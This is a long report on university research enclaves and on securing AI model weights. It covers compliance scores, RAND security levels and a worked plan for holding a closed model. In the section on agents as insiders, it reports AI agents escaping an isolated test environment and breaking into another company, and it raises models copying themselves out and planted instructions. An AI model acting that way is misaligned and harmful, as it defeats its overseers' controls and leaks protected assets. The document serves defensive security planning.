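COGR draws its dividing line at $100 million of research spending a year. The federal programme's figures are low because they leave out the cost of the controls, on the grounds that contractors were already required to have them. The Small Business Administration's estimate for a self-assessment is more than ten times the programme's, and checking a system can hardly account for the difference. Neither COGR's figures nor the federal programme's include the cost of new cluster hardware or software.

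A university should therefore budget separately for building the controls, running them, and proving that they work. The proof can be expensive compared with the research it supports. If a professor has a $150,000 defence subcontract, an outside assessment at the federal estimate of $117,768 would equal 79 per cent of it. If ten such projects shared one enclave, the same assessment would cost each about $11,800. This is a good reason to put all the university's defence work in one enclave, and to ask before signing a small contract whether its CUI clause is necessary.

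### Whether a good score means a secure enclave

Lawsuits provide the clearest evidence that scores can be misleading. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

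Two of these cases involved universities. In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million over 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. The Justice Department alleged that the university had not implemented required controls and had misstated when it would do so. The former chief information officer of its applied research laboratory brought the case. In September 2025 the research corporation that handles Georgia Tech's contracts agreed to pay $875,000. The Justice Department alleged that a cybersecurity laboratory there had gone without antivirus software and, until 2020, without a security plan. It also alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98, the same as the enclave in the example above, for a campus-wide system that did not exist. Neither settlement determined liability, and Georgia Tech had denied that the research involved confidential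 information.

More recent cases against companies follow the same pattern. Logzone reported a nearly perfect score, but a Defense Department audit found it highly inaccurate. The company settled for roughly $500,000 in June 2026, Washington Technology reports. In November, ILC Dover and a related company, which make defence and aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million. The allegations included missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and protected files in an unsuitable cloud service, but no specific breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

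These cases suggest that self-assessment fails at least some of the time, but they can't show how often, because whistleblowers and auditors don't pick contractors at random. The penalties were also for false statements rather than leaks. A university that honestly reported a score of 40 might lose a contract, but it would face much less legal risk than one that claimed 110 and couldn't support it.

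#### The case for outside assessors

The Cyber AB calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" because the people who assess a system are often those who run it, and they know that their managers may read any gap as a personal failure. Its own self-assessment lacked rigour, which staff discovered only after paying for a practice assessment and then undergoing a government one. The organisation accredits the assessors and would lose its purpose without them, but admitting its own mistake makes its account more believable.

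About 2,000 contractors have obtained level 2 certificates since early 2025. The Cyber AB counts this as evidence of better security, but it does not compare breaches among certified and uncertified contractors. Without that comparison, the certificates show only that an outsider checked the controls and found them in place. That check is still useful, because a false score like Logzone's would be much harder to maintain when an assessor asks to see the system.

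Self-assessment lets some contractors claim controls they don't have. Outside assessment reduces that, but honest contractors have to pay for proof and may be pushed towards designs that an assessor recognises. The choice therefore depends partly on which of these problems does more harm. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to check self-scores at random and require outside certificates only for the most sensitive contracts. The department already carries out some checks, and CASC also wants the requirements to depend on how sensitive the data are.

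#### What a perfect score leaves out

Even an accurate score measures the controls more than the risk. An enclave that scored 110 in April 2026 would probably still have scored 110 on 7 May, when working exploits for new Linux flaws were public and no patch existed. Running two projects on the same node barely affects the score, but it determined whether an ordinary user in one project could have read the other's files that day.

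CASC and the Cyber AB largely agree about which controls help most. Both name two-factor authentication, giving people only the access they need, and fixing known flaws quickly. These are opinions from experience, and neither organisation measured the effect, but a university with little money should probably start with these controls.

Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, give more direct evidence. Dundee pays an outside company for one every year and shows the results on request. Operators seldom publish their results, partly because details of an unfixed flaw would help an attacker, so data suppliers should ask to read the latest report in confidence. The Cyber AB wants CMMC to include penetration tests, but acknowledges that many contractors skip them because of the cost. On a cluster, the testers should first try to break in from an ordinary user's account, and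 then with root on a node outside the enclave. A test that only attacks from the internet would miss the threat from other users of the cluster, which is the main reason for building the enclave.

Staff can run simpler tests themselves for very little money.

| Control | What the documents show | A test that could prove them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing former members | A written procedure | Try to sign in with the account of someone who left last month |
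| Clearing GPUs | The clean-up script | Search GPU memory for a pattern that the previous job left |
| Output checking | A policy and a log of approvals | Submit an artificial table with a small count in a hidden column |
| Security updates | A monthly report | Compare the software running on every node with the latest secure version |
| Activity logs | A retention period | Ask the security team, without warning, to list every file one account opened last Tuesday |

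The last test deserves the most attention from a hospital or genome repository. If an enclave's staff can produce that list within an hour, they can give data suppliers a much better answer after a break-in than "no evidence of disclosure".

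## How model weights differ from controlled data

Anyone who has an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), along with its design and enough processors, can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A university could keep secret weights in the same enclave as its genomes or defence designs, but the weights attract different thieves, and some controls that work well for patient records do little to protect weights.

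### Which weights need to stay secret

Many models on academic clusters are public, so anyone can download another copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the main reference on the subject, the American research organisation RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model.

Public weights still need protection against tampering. Someone who can write to a cluster's shared model directory could replace a popular model with a version that gives wrong answers to certain questions. Files in some older formats can also contain hidden code that runs when a program loads them. A centre can prevent most of this by keeping one read-only copy of each model and comparing its checksum with the publisher's.

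Four kinds of weights need secrecy.

| Weights | Example | Why they are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed from a developer | A company lets a laboratory run its closed model on the laboratory's own machines | The contract requires it, and the company sells access to the model |
| Unreleased, under evaluation | Outside researchers test a model for dangerous abilities before its launch | Nobody yet knows how much harm the model could do |
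| Biological, judged hazardous | A model trained on virus genomes might help someone design a more dangerous virus | Anyone with the weights could use it without supervision |
| Trained on controlled data | A language model trained on clinic letters | The model may have memorised patients' details |

The last row includes generative models trained on NIH's controlled-access genomes, which approved users may share only with one another. It also includes public models that a team has retrained on controlled data. The team can often save its changes in a separate file called an adapter, which might be 200 megabytes when the public model is 140 gigabytes. Only the adapter is secret, but it is small enough to email in a few pieces.

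A university should first ask whether it needs a copy of the weights. If a team only wants to send prompts to an unreleased model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give the team access over the internet. The university then has to protect only the prompts, the responses and the team's passwords.

### Weights and patient records compared

The table compares a large closed language model with a hospital dataset of a few thousand patients.

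| Point | Patient records | Weights of a large closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants them | Identity thieves, insurers, people who know a patient | Rival companies, criminals, foreign governments |
| Is a fragment useful? | Yes, one row can harm someone | Probably not, if it is very small |
| Size | Often megabytes, though genomes take terabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes |
| Who must read them | The few researchers on the project | One server, which can answer hundreds of users |
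| Time in GPU memory | Usually the length of a job | Weeks or months while the model is in service |
| Copying through answers | Results can reveal individuals | Answers can help to train an imitation |
| Legal duty to protect them | HIPAA, or an access agreement | Usually only a contract |

Model weights and controlled data attract some of the same attackers. Governments also want genomes, which is partly why NIH bars institutions in six countries from its repositories. But a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to want a table of data on 2,000 heart patients, while the weights of a leading AI model could save a rival state years of work.

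#### Size and fragments

A large model's weights are easier to guard than patient records in one respect. A dishonest researcher can memorise a patient's diagnosis or photograph it on her screen, but she cannot copy a terabyte of weights either way. An enclave can therefore protect a large model by limiting how much data can leave, even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

A thief may need much less than the full file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version rounded to 4 bits can still perform well. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, but a quarter of its 4-bit version would take up only 125 gigabytes. RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective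 size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. It says that stealing only 1 per cent of the weights would probably be useless, but that this could change.

Small models largely lack the protection that size provides. A biological model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and either would fit on a phone. A university might consider this model more dangerous than a language model a hundred times larger, yet find it much harder to prevent someone from copying it off the cluster.

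#### Who has to read the weights

A researcher studying heart disease usually has to see the patient table, or at least run her own programs on it. Most people who use a language model never need access to its weights. They send questions to an inference server, a program that holds the weights in memory and returns answers. A laboratory can therefore serve hundreds of users while letting almost nobody open the weights file.

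Academics often want model weights for work that requires direct access to them. Interpretability researchers, for example, study how a model works by examining and changing its internal calculations. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights, so any user could copy the model. Fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular purpose, can create the same problem unless the university builds a more restricted service for it.

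#### Exposure in GPU memory

The scheduler can clear a GPU after an ordinary job, but an inference server keeps the weights in GPU memory for as long as it runs. An intruder therefore has much more time to reach the weights, which do not change during that period.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three ways to steal weights from memory without taking over the inference server. An attacker can use another machine on the same management network, use another GPU on the same fast internal links, or attach a device to the server's hardware. Standard AI software makes all three easier because it stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. In earlier work cited in the paper, attackers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between the processor and the GPU.

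Confidential computing protects that traffic, but the weights remain unencrypted in the memory of the Nvidia GPUs that Jain and colleagues discuss, so someone who can probe the hardware directly may still be able to read them. They estimate that confidential computing also makes answers 10 to 20 per cent slower.

Their own software scatters the weights around the GPU's memory in shuffled order, so a stolen copy of the memory is hard to reassemble. They report speeds close to normal. The software does not protect against someone who controls the server's operating system, because that person can find out where each piece went. It would therefore help little on a cluster where the main worry is an intruder with root on the node running the model.

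#### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weight file. In distillation, the thief asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In extraction, the thief uses carefully chosen questions to calculate some of the weights. The experts RAND consulted were very unsure how well either method would work against leading models.

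Output checking does not help much against someone who queries a model to train another model on its answers. A checker can see that a table contains a small count, but an answer about organic chemistry looks the same whether a student wants to learn the subject or a rival wants training data. Misuse is easier to detect from the volume and pattern of questions, combined across all accounts that might be working together. RAND also recommends limiting how quickly each account can get answers. Hiding the model's intermediate reasoning makes the answers less useful for training, but it also makes the model harder to study.

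### The US export rule on closed weights

On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had to comply with most of it by 15 May, according to the Government Accountability Office.

The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the main exceptions. Open weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export their weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Anyone storing the most advanced American models abroad would have had to meet strict security conditions.

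Few universities could have trained a model large enough for the rule to cover. A campus cluster with 1,000 GPUs, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about eight years to reach the threshold of 10^26 calculations. The rule mattered more to a university that borrowed a company's model and wanted to share it with a partner abroad.

The Commerce Department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The accompanying guidance was about chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department promised a replacement only "in the future".

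An announcement does not remove a rule from the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. Pillsbury says companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department had said it planned to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes, so it is unclear whether the control on weights would have survived.

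As of March 2026, the control therefore seemed to remain in the regulations but go unenforced. The department could change its policy quickly, so a university should ask its export control office before sending closed weights abroad. Older rules can also apply. If a team trains a model on ITAR data and the model can reproduce that data, the university should treat the weights as ITAR data.

For most other weights, the main obligation comes from the developer's contract. No general US law protects weights the way HIPAA protects hospital records. A developer can sue a thief under trade secret law, but only if the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, which is one reason the contract may set detailed security requirements.

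### Security levels for weights

NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind most American enclaves, is for information whose disclosure would have a "moderate" impact, meaning serious but not catastrophic harm. Its supplement, SP 800-172, adds measures for information that is likely to attract advanced persistent threats, skilled and well-funded intruders who may stay inside a system for months. These measures include requiring two people to approve critical operations, actively searching for intruders, and planting false information to mislead them. An agency has to ask for these measures in a contract, and the highest level of CMMC uses a selection of them.

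Neither standard is specific to AI. RAND created the scale that most later work on weights uses. It has five security levels (SLs), each corresponding to a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests, security staff on call at all hours |
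| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, dedicated machines, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

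To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each type of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use the method that defence guards against. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

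The levels are therefore based on expert opinion rather than tests of real systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the measures as a rough guide, not a compliance standard.

#### How SL3 restricts access

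SL3 is the most relevant level for a university, because it is the first that covers dishonest insiders. RAND says that even authorised users should not be able to read the weight file directly. It suggests three alternatives:

- Users call a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns an answer.
- They run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave.
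- They work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic devices.

Reviewing the functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight can leak a full model if a program calls it a trillion times. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts wanted access limited to a few dozen people in all, while others thought such limits unnecessary or impractical.

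#### Work on the higher levels since 2024

*Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and several groups have since worked on reaching the higher levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to help a system move from SL3 to SL4 by detecting a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. The goal is to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

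*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for the top level, written for a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Like the guidance for research clusters, it adapts NIST SP 800-53.

The draft also uses enclaves, but they are much stricter than a university's. A "Weight Enclave" occupies a single building and sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks. Staff have to test and sign every program before it runs inside, so nobody can write and run code interactively, the way most graduate students do.

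Some of the necessary equipment and methods do not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the main processor to isolate their memory. They also doubt whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, and whether developers could still train a model across several sites.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes the same priorities in a ranking of possible work on AI security by more than 20 leaders and experts. They ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. That conflict of interest matters more for the proposals on testing and auditing than for these two.

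A developer may also want to protect its know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's scale to methods for improving models. A researcher can reveal some of these methods in a short conversation, so limiting data transfers out of an enclave does not protect them. A university that evaluates an unreleased model should find out exactly what its researchers will learn about how the developer built it, and share that information only with those who need it.

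### The level a university enclave could reach

Nobody appears to have published an assessment of a university enclave against RAND's security levels. Judging from the designs in earlier sections, a well-run enclave that meets NIST SP 800-171 probably reaches SL2 and has some of the measures for SL3, though individual enclaves will differ. The SP 800-171 measures are only one item in RAND's long list for SL3.

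| SL3 measure | What a typical enclave does |
|---|---|
| Users cannot read weights directly | Project members can open the project's files |
| Machines that hold weights have no less secure uses | Nodes may return to ordinary jobs |
| Production systems get critical updates within seven days | Possible, but long jobs can cause delays |
| Staff with access to weights undergo extensive screening every six months | Training and signed rules, seldom repeated screening |
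| An elite outside team attacks the system, with access to its design | An ordinary penetration test, if any |
| Two independent layers of security | Often one login system and one team of administrators |

Some universities would find even SL2 difficult because it requires qualified security staff to be available day and night. North Carolina State's enclave, for example, once had one dedicated security employee. A small separate cluster like Purdue's Weber could get closest to SL3, because it has few users and its own machines. A whole shared cluster would be much harder to bring up to that level because its boundary is large.

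Almost no university can meet SL4, which requires specialised hardware, four independent layers of security and a team with experience of defending against intelligence agencies. A university should not cite a perfect SP 800-171 score to a developer as evidence that its enclave can stop a determined state.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-known example of a closed model on a shared research supercomputer comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the laboratory agreed to run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install the model, and researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

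Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network before using OpenAI's o3 model on it. The machine was running o3 by 28 August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Venado, then the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer, has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. Its planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

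A classified network has advantages over a campus enclave. It is separate from the public internet, and its users need government security clearances, which involve much deeper checks than most universities can make. These clearances partly address the vetting problem that Thiergart and colleagues could not solve for private companies.

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos National Laboratory says how it guards the model weights on Venado. Their announcements do not explain whether researchers can read the file or only ask the model questions, who holds the encryption keys, or whether OpenAI can inspect the logs. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, repeats much of the laboratory's account. Venado shows that a developer will place a closed model on a machine that several laboratories share, at least when the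 government provides the security, but the published accounts give a university very little to copy.

### Known thefts and leaks

No theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report mentions other security breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, and warns that current security may not be enough against sophisticated attackers.

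This record is only modestly reassuring. A company might not know that its weights had been stolen, or might not disclose the theft, and the thief could run the model privately for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Leaks by people who received the weights legitimately are better documented. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week of its announcement. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

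The LLaMA leak is a useful warning for universities. Meta checked who was requesting the model but then let approved applicants download it, much as a hospital might mail a disc of records to every approved researcher. Once hundreds of people have copies, the developer cannot control them all and may not be able to tell which copy leaked.

### AI agents as insiders

An authorised user may now give work to an AI agent, which can read files, write programs and submit jobs under her account. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that in 2026 AI agents left a test environment their developer had believed isolated and broke into another company. Enclave designers therefore have to include an authorised user's agent among the adversaries they plan for.

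An agent can leak weights without having harmful aims. Suppose a postdoc asks one to find out why a model loads slowly. The agent copies the weights to a faster disk that every cluster user can read, measures an improvement and reports success. Planted instructions, as in Li's example of the failed job, are another risk.

Some of the usual defences against insiders, such as background checks and signed promises, do not work on agents. Nor does relying on colleagues to notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees who took data were convicted. An agent has no colleagues to notice such behaviour, and it can copy a file within seconds of starting work.

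Access limits still work. A centre can give each agent its own account with fewer permissions than its user has, let it query the model but not open the weight file, and require a person to approve any transfer out of the enclave. It should also log the agent's actions separately, so staff can tell them apart from the user's.

The model itself could be the insider if it can write and run code on the machines that hold its weights. Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to copy themselves out among the threats to an SL5 system. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this, though they say that many defences against state attackers would also help. They require experiments designed by a model to run outside the Weight Enclave, which is a sensible precaution at any security level. A university could do this by running the model's programs on nodes that cannot mount the weights.

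### Whether the enclave method carries over

The known leaks are the best argument for using enclaves. LLaMA leaked after Meta let researchers take copies away, which trusted research environments exist to prevent. If those researchers had worked on the model inside an enclave, someone would have had to get a very large file past the controls on outgoing data to leak it.

Weights suit this arrangement better than patient records do. Most users can work without reading the file, and a limit on outgoing data can stop a thief from removing a large model, though it would never catch one patient's diagnosis. Many of the attack methods on RAND's list, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and forgotten copies in less secure places, are familiar to anyone who runs an enclave. A university with project-isolated storage, named users and good logs already has much of what it needs to protect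 weights. The SL5 draft keeps the same basic method and makes each part stricter.

Universities built their enclaves for data that few powerful attackers want, and they demonstrate security with documents and scores that do not test the enclaves against such attackers. Storing a leading developer's weights there could attract a kind of intruder the staff have never faced. Stealing one project's records harms the people in that project, but a thief could use a dangerous model against anyone, and a breach notice would not help those people protect themselves.

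The strongest scientific reasons to keep weights on campus involve inspecting the model, changing it and running new code many times a day. An enclave that allows this probably also lets its users copy the weights. If it only lets them query the model, they might as well use the developer's own service, and the university has taken on the risk for little benefit. RAND's server with limited output is a possible compromise, but it works poorly for small models and is harder to build than an ordinary project directory.

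The argument against enclaves is convincing for any weights that a capable state would seriously try to steal. A university should use those remotely, or through a national laboratory that has the government's help. An enclave is much better than sending out copies for a licensed model of moderate value, where the likely threats are a careless researcher, a dishonest one or a criminal with a stolen password. Small hazardous models are the most difficult case, because they may need strong protection but are easier to copy out than large ones. A university should probably not hold such a model unless it can build an interface that keeps users from reading the weights.

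## A worked plan for holding restricted weights on a university cluster

This example is invented. A laboratory at an American university wants to train a language model to find drug side effects in clinic letters. A company lends it a closed model with 70 billion parameters (weights) under an agreement that forbids redistribution. A hospital supplies 30,000 letters under a DUA, with names and addresses removed but dates left in. The cluster has 300 users. The project team has a professor, two postdocs, three doctoral students and a data manager, and the project runs from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028.

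The university has to hold both the weights and the hospital's letters because the hospital will not let the letters go to the company. This is less safe than leaving the weights on the company's servers and sending prompts there.

### The two agreements

The professor settles four points with the company before she signs:

- **What counts as the model.** The ban on redistribution should cover converted copies, training checkpoints and adapters.
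- **Who may handle it.** The cluster's administrators do not belong to the laboratory, so giving them access could count as redistribution. The agreement names two of them.
- **What the company may inspect.** Some prompts will contain text from the letters, and the hospital has not approved the company to see it. The company can therefore see how many queries each person made but not what they asked.
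- **Who gets the adapter.** An adapter trained on the letters may have memorised some of them, so it stays at the university even if the company would like a copy.

She also asks the company to put a hidden mark in the laboratory's copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that marking models this way requires few resources and is a fairly robust way to trace a leak. If the model appears online, the mark could show whether the laboratory's copy was the source, though it would not prevent the leak.

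The agreement lets the company sue but cannot retrieve a published file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them that way anyway. The rest of the plan therefore assumes that somebody will ignore the agreement or forget its terms.

### Whom the plan should stop

The plan is meant to stop a careless team member, other cluster users, an intruder with root on an ordinary node, and a dishonest researcher on the team who has no administrator rights. It is not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

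Even a leading AI company has set similar limits on its security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model. About 5 per cent of its staff worked in security or related roles. The protections still excluded state attackers who target Anthropic specifically and insiders who can obtain access to the machines that process the weights. A campus computing centre should not promise more than that, and the professor tells the company so in writing.

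### Placement, storage and nodes

A separate cluster would take at least a year to build, and the project lasts only a year. A commercial cloud would be quicker, but the hospital would have to approve it and the GPUs would be expensive. The university therefore sets aside a small part of its own cluster, with a separate virtual network and one gateway that all outbound traffic must pass through. This probably gives the weights SL2 protection on RAND's scale, with some measures from SL3.

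The weights and the letters go into separate encrypted project volumes, because they have different owners and only four of the seven team members may see the letters.

| Volume | Contents | Size limit | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The original model, read-only | 150 GB | The model service and approved jobs |
| Letters | Letters, adapters and working files | 30 GB | The four people named in the DUA, through approved jobs |

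The size limits are deliberately tight. At two bytes a parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, so the weights volume has no room for a second copy. The other volume is too small for even a four-bit copy, which takes up 35 GB. Staff do not back up the weights because the company can send them again.

Two custodians, the data manager and a member of the university's security office, should each hold half of the key to the weights volume, so that neither can unlock it alone. Thiergart and colleagues recommend splitting keys this way for the most sensitive models. Anthropic uses a similar rule for its staff. Anyone who needs access to weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. The university can copy this fairly easily with one model and two custodians, but if the service crashes on a Friday night, it may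 stay down until Monday.

Two nodes can use the weights. Each has four 80 GB GPUs, for a total of 320 GB of memory, which leaves 180 GB for processing queries after the model has loaded. The first node runs the model service all year, which costs about $70,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour in the earlier example. The second is assigned to the project for a total of about 60 days, for fine-tuning and interpretability jobs, which costs $11,500. It runs other people's jobs for the rest of the year and restarts with a clean software image whenever it switches between the two uses.

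Reserving the second node all year would cost another $58,600. It would protect against an intruder who had altered the node's firmware, a change that can survive a restart. Such an intruder is probably more capable than the adversaries this plan is meant to stop, so the university does not reserve the node all year.

Nobody can sign in to the service node while the model is loaded. To repair the node, an administrator has to restart it, which removes the model from memory. The custodians then release the key again.

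### Reading the file or querying a service

The most important choice is whether researchers can read the weight files or only query a service that holds them. If all six researchers can read the files, any of them can copy the model, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords or takes over a program they run. If they can only send queries, a thief has to compromise a custodian, an administrator or the service itself.

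Google DeepMind has the same aim for its own staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many people can access weights on their own authority. It says developers therefore need interfaces that support ordinary machine learning work and that security staff can then harden.

#### What research loses

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examine which kinds of research work with closed commercial models. A closed model is enough to show that some behaviour is possible, or to propose answers that researchers can check themselves. It is much less reliable for measuring or comparing models, for three reasons:

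- The provider may change the model without notice. Scores on one test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models.
- Hidden instructions, filters and search tools may affect the answers, so researchers cannot tell what the model itself contributed.
- The service may return only text, without the probabilities that the model assigned to different words.

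The laboratory can avoid most of these problems because it runs the service. The weight file never changes, the team writes all the instructions, and the service can return the probabilities of the most likely words. A doctoral student measuring how often the model misses a side effect therefore loses very little by not having the file.

Interpretability research loses much more. Suppose a postdoc wants to know why the model sometimes reads "no sign of a rash" as a report of a rash. She could use activation patching, which works roughly as follows:

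1. She runs the model on "a rash" and records the numbers that each layer produces.
2. She runs it on "no sign of a rash" and replaces one layer's numbers with those from the first run.
3. If the answer changes, that layer probably helps the model handle the word "no".
4. She repeats this for the other layers and for different sentences.

She can't do any of this with a service that returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models cannot support this kind of research, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about some alignment research.

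Fine-tuning also needs more than text access. Without fine-tuning, the laboratory could not adapt the model to clinic letters, and safety researchers would lose an important test. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and so gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do. Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with full access can also mount stronger attacks on a model.

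#### A service with reviewed functions

Researchers can do some of this work without the file. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a system in which researchers write experiments on a model's internal calculations in ordinary code and send them to a remote service, which runs them on a shared copy of the model. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European cluster. Both projects are mainly meant to save researchers the cost of running large models. They show how the postdoc could work, but a laboratory should not assume that such a service can keep weights secret, because users who can run any code alongside the model could write code that returns the weights.

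The laboratory therefore offers a short list of functions that the security office has reviewed. Researchers can ask for an answer with probabilities, compare or replace a layer's values, or fine-tune an adapter with a standard method. The functions return results such as a score for each layer, and the adapter stays inside the enclave.

| Work | Reading the files | Text-only service | Service with reviewed functions |
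|---|---|---|---|
| Testing prompts and accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring the model's confidence | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | No | Yes, in the forms the functions allow |
| Standard fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes, but the adapter stays inside |
| Inventing a new training method | Yes | No | Only after a review of the code |
| Studying the weights themselves | Yes | No | Rarely |

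The laboratory chooses the reviewed functions. The main drawback is slower work. If each new function takes two working days to review, the postdoc may wait that long to try an idea she could test in ten minutes with the file. Thiergart and colleagues accept a similar drawback, since their ban on interactive coding also covers fine-tuning and interpretability work.

She can avoid some of the delay by developing her method on a public model of about the same size, where nobody has to review her code, and then submitting the finished version. If the public model makes the same mistake with rashes, she may not need the closed one.

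It is still uncertain how much less safe the reviewed functions are than a text-only service. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different kinds of access affect model theft as an open question. A laboratory that mainly studies the weights themselves would find even this service too restrictive. It should use an open model if it can, or negotiate file access for one or two people in an isolated room.

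### What can leave each day

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if an intruder finds a way around the reviewed functions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

The time needed to copy a file off the cluster is its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries 125 MB a second, so someone could copy the 140 GB model in about 19 minutes. Copying it would take 140 days under a cap of 1 GB a day.

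| File | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 1 GB a day | Cap of 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days | 1,400 days |
| Four-bit copy | 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 35 days | 350 days |
| Adapter | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | Within a day | 2 days |
| All 30,000 letters | 90 MB | Under a second | Within a day | Within a day |
| One patient's row or letter | 3 KB | Almost instantly | Within a day | Within a day |

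Brown and colleagues show that research on compression is shortening these times, so the laboratory should treat them as upper limits.

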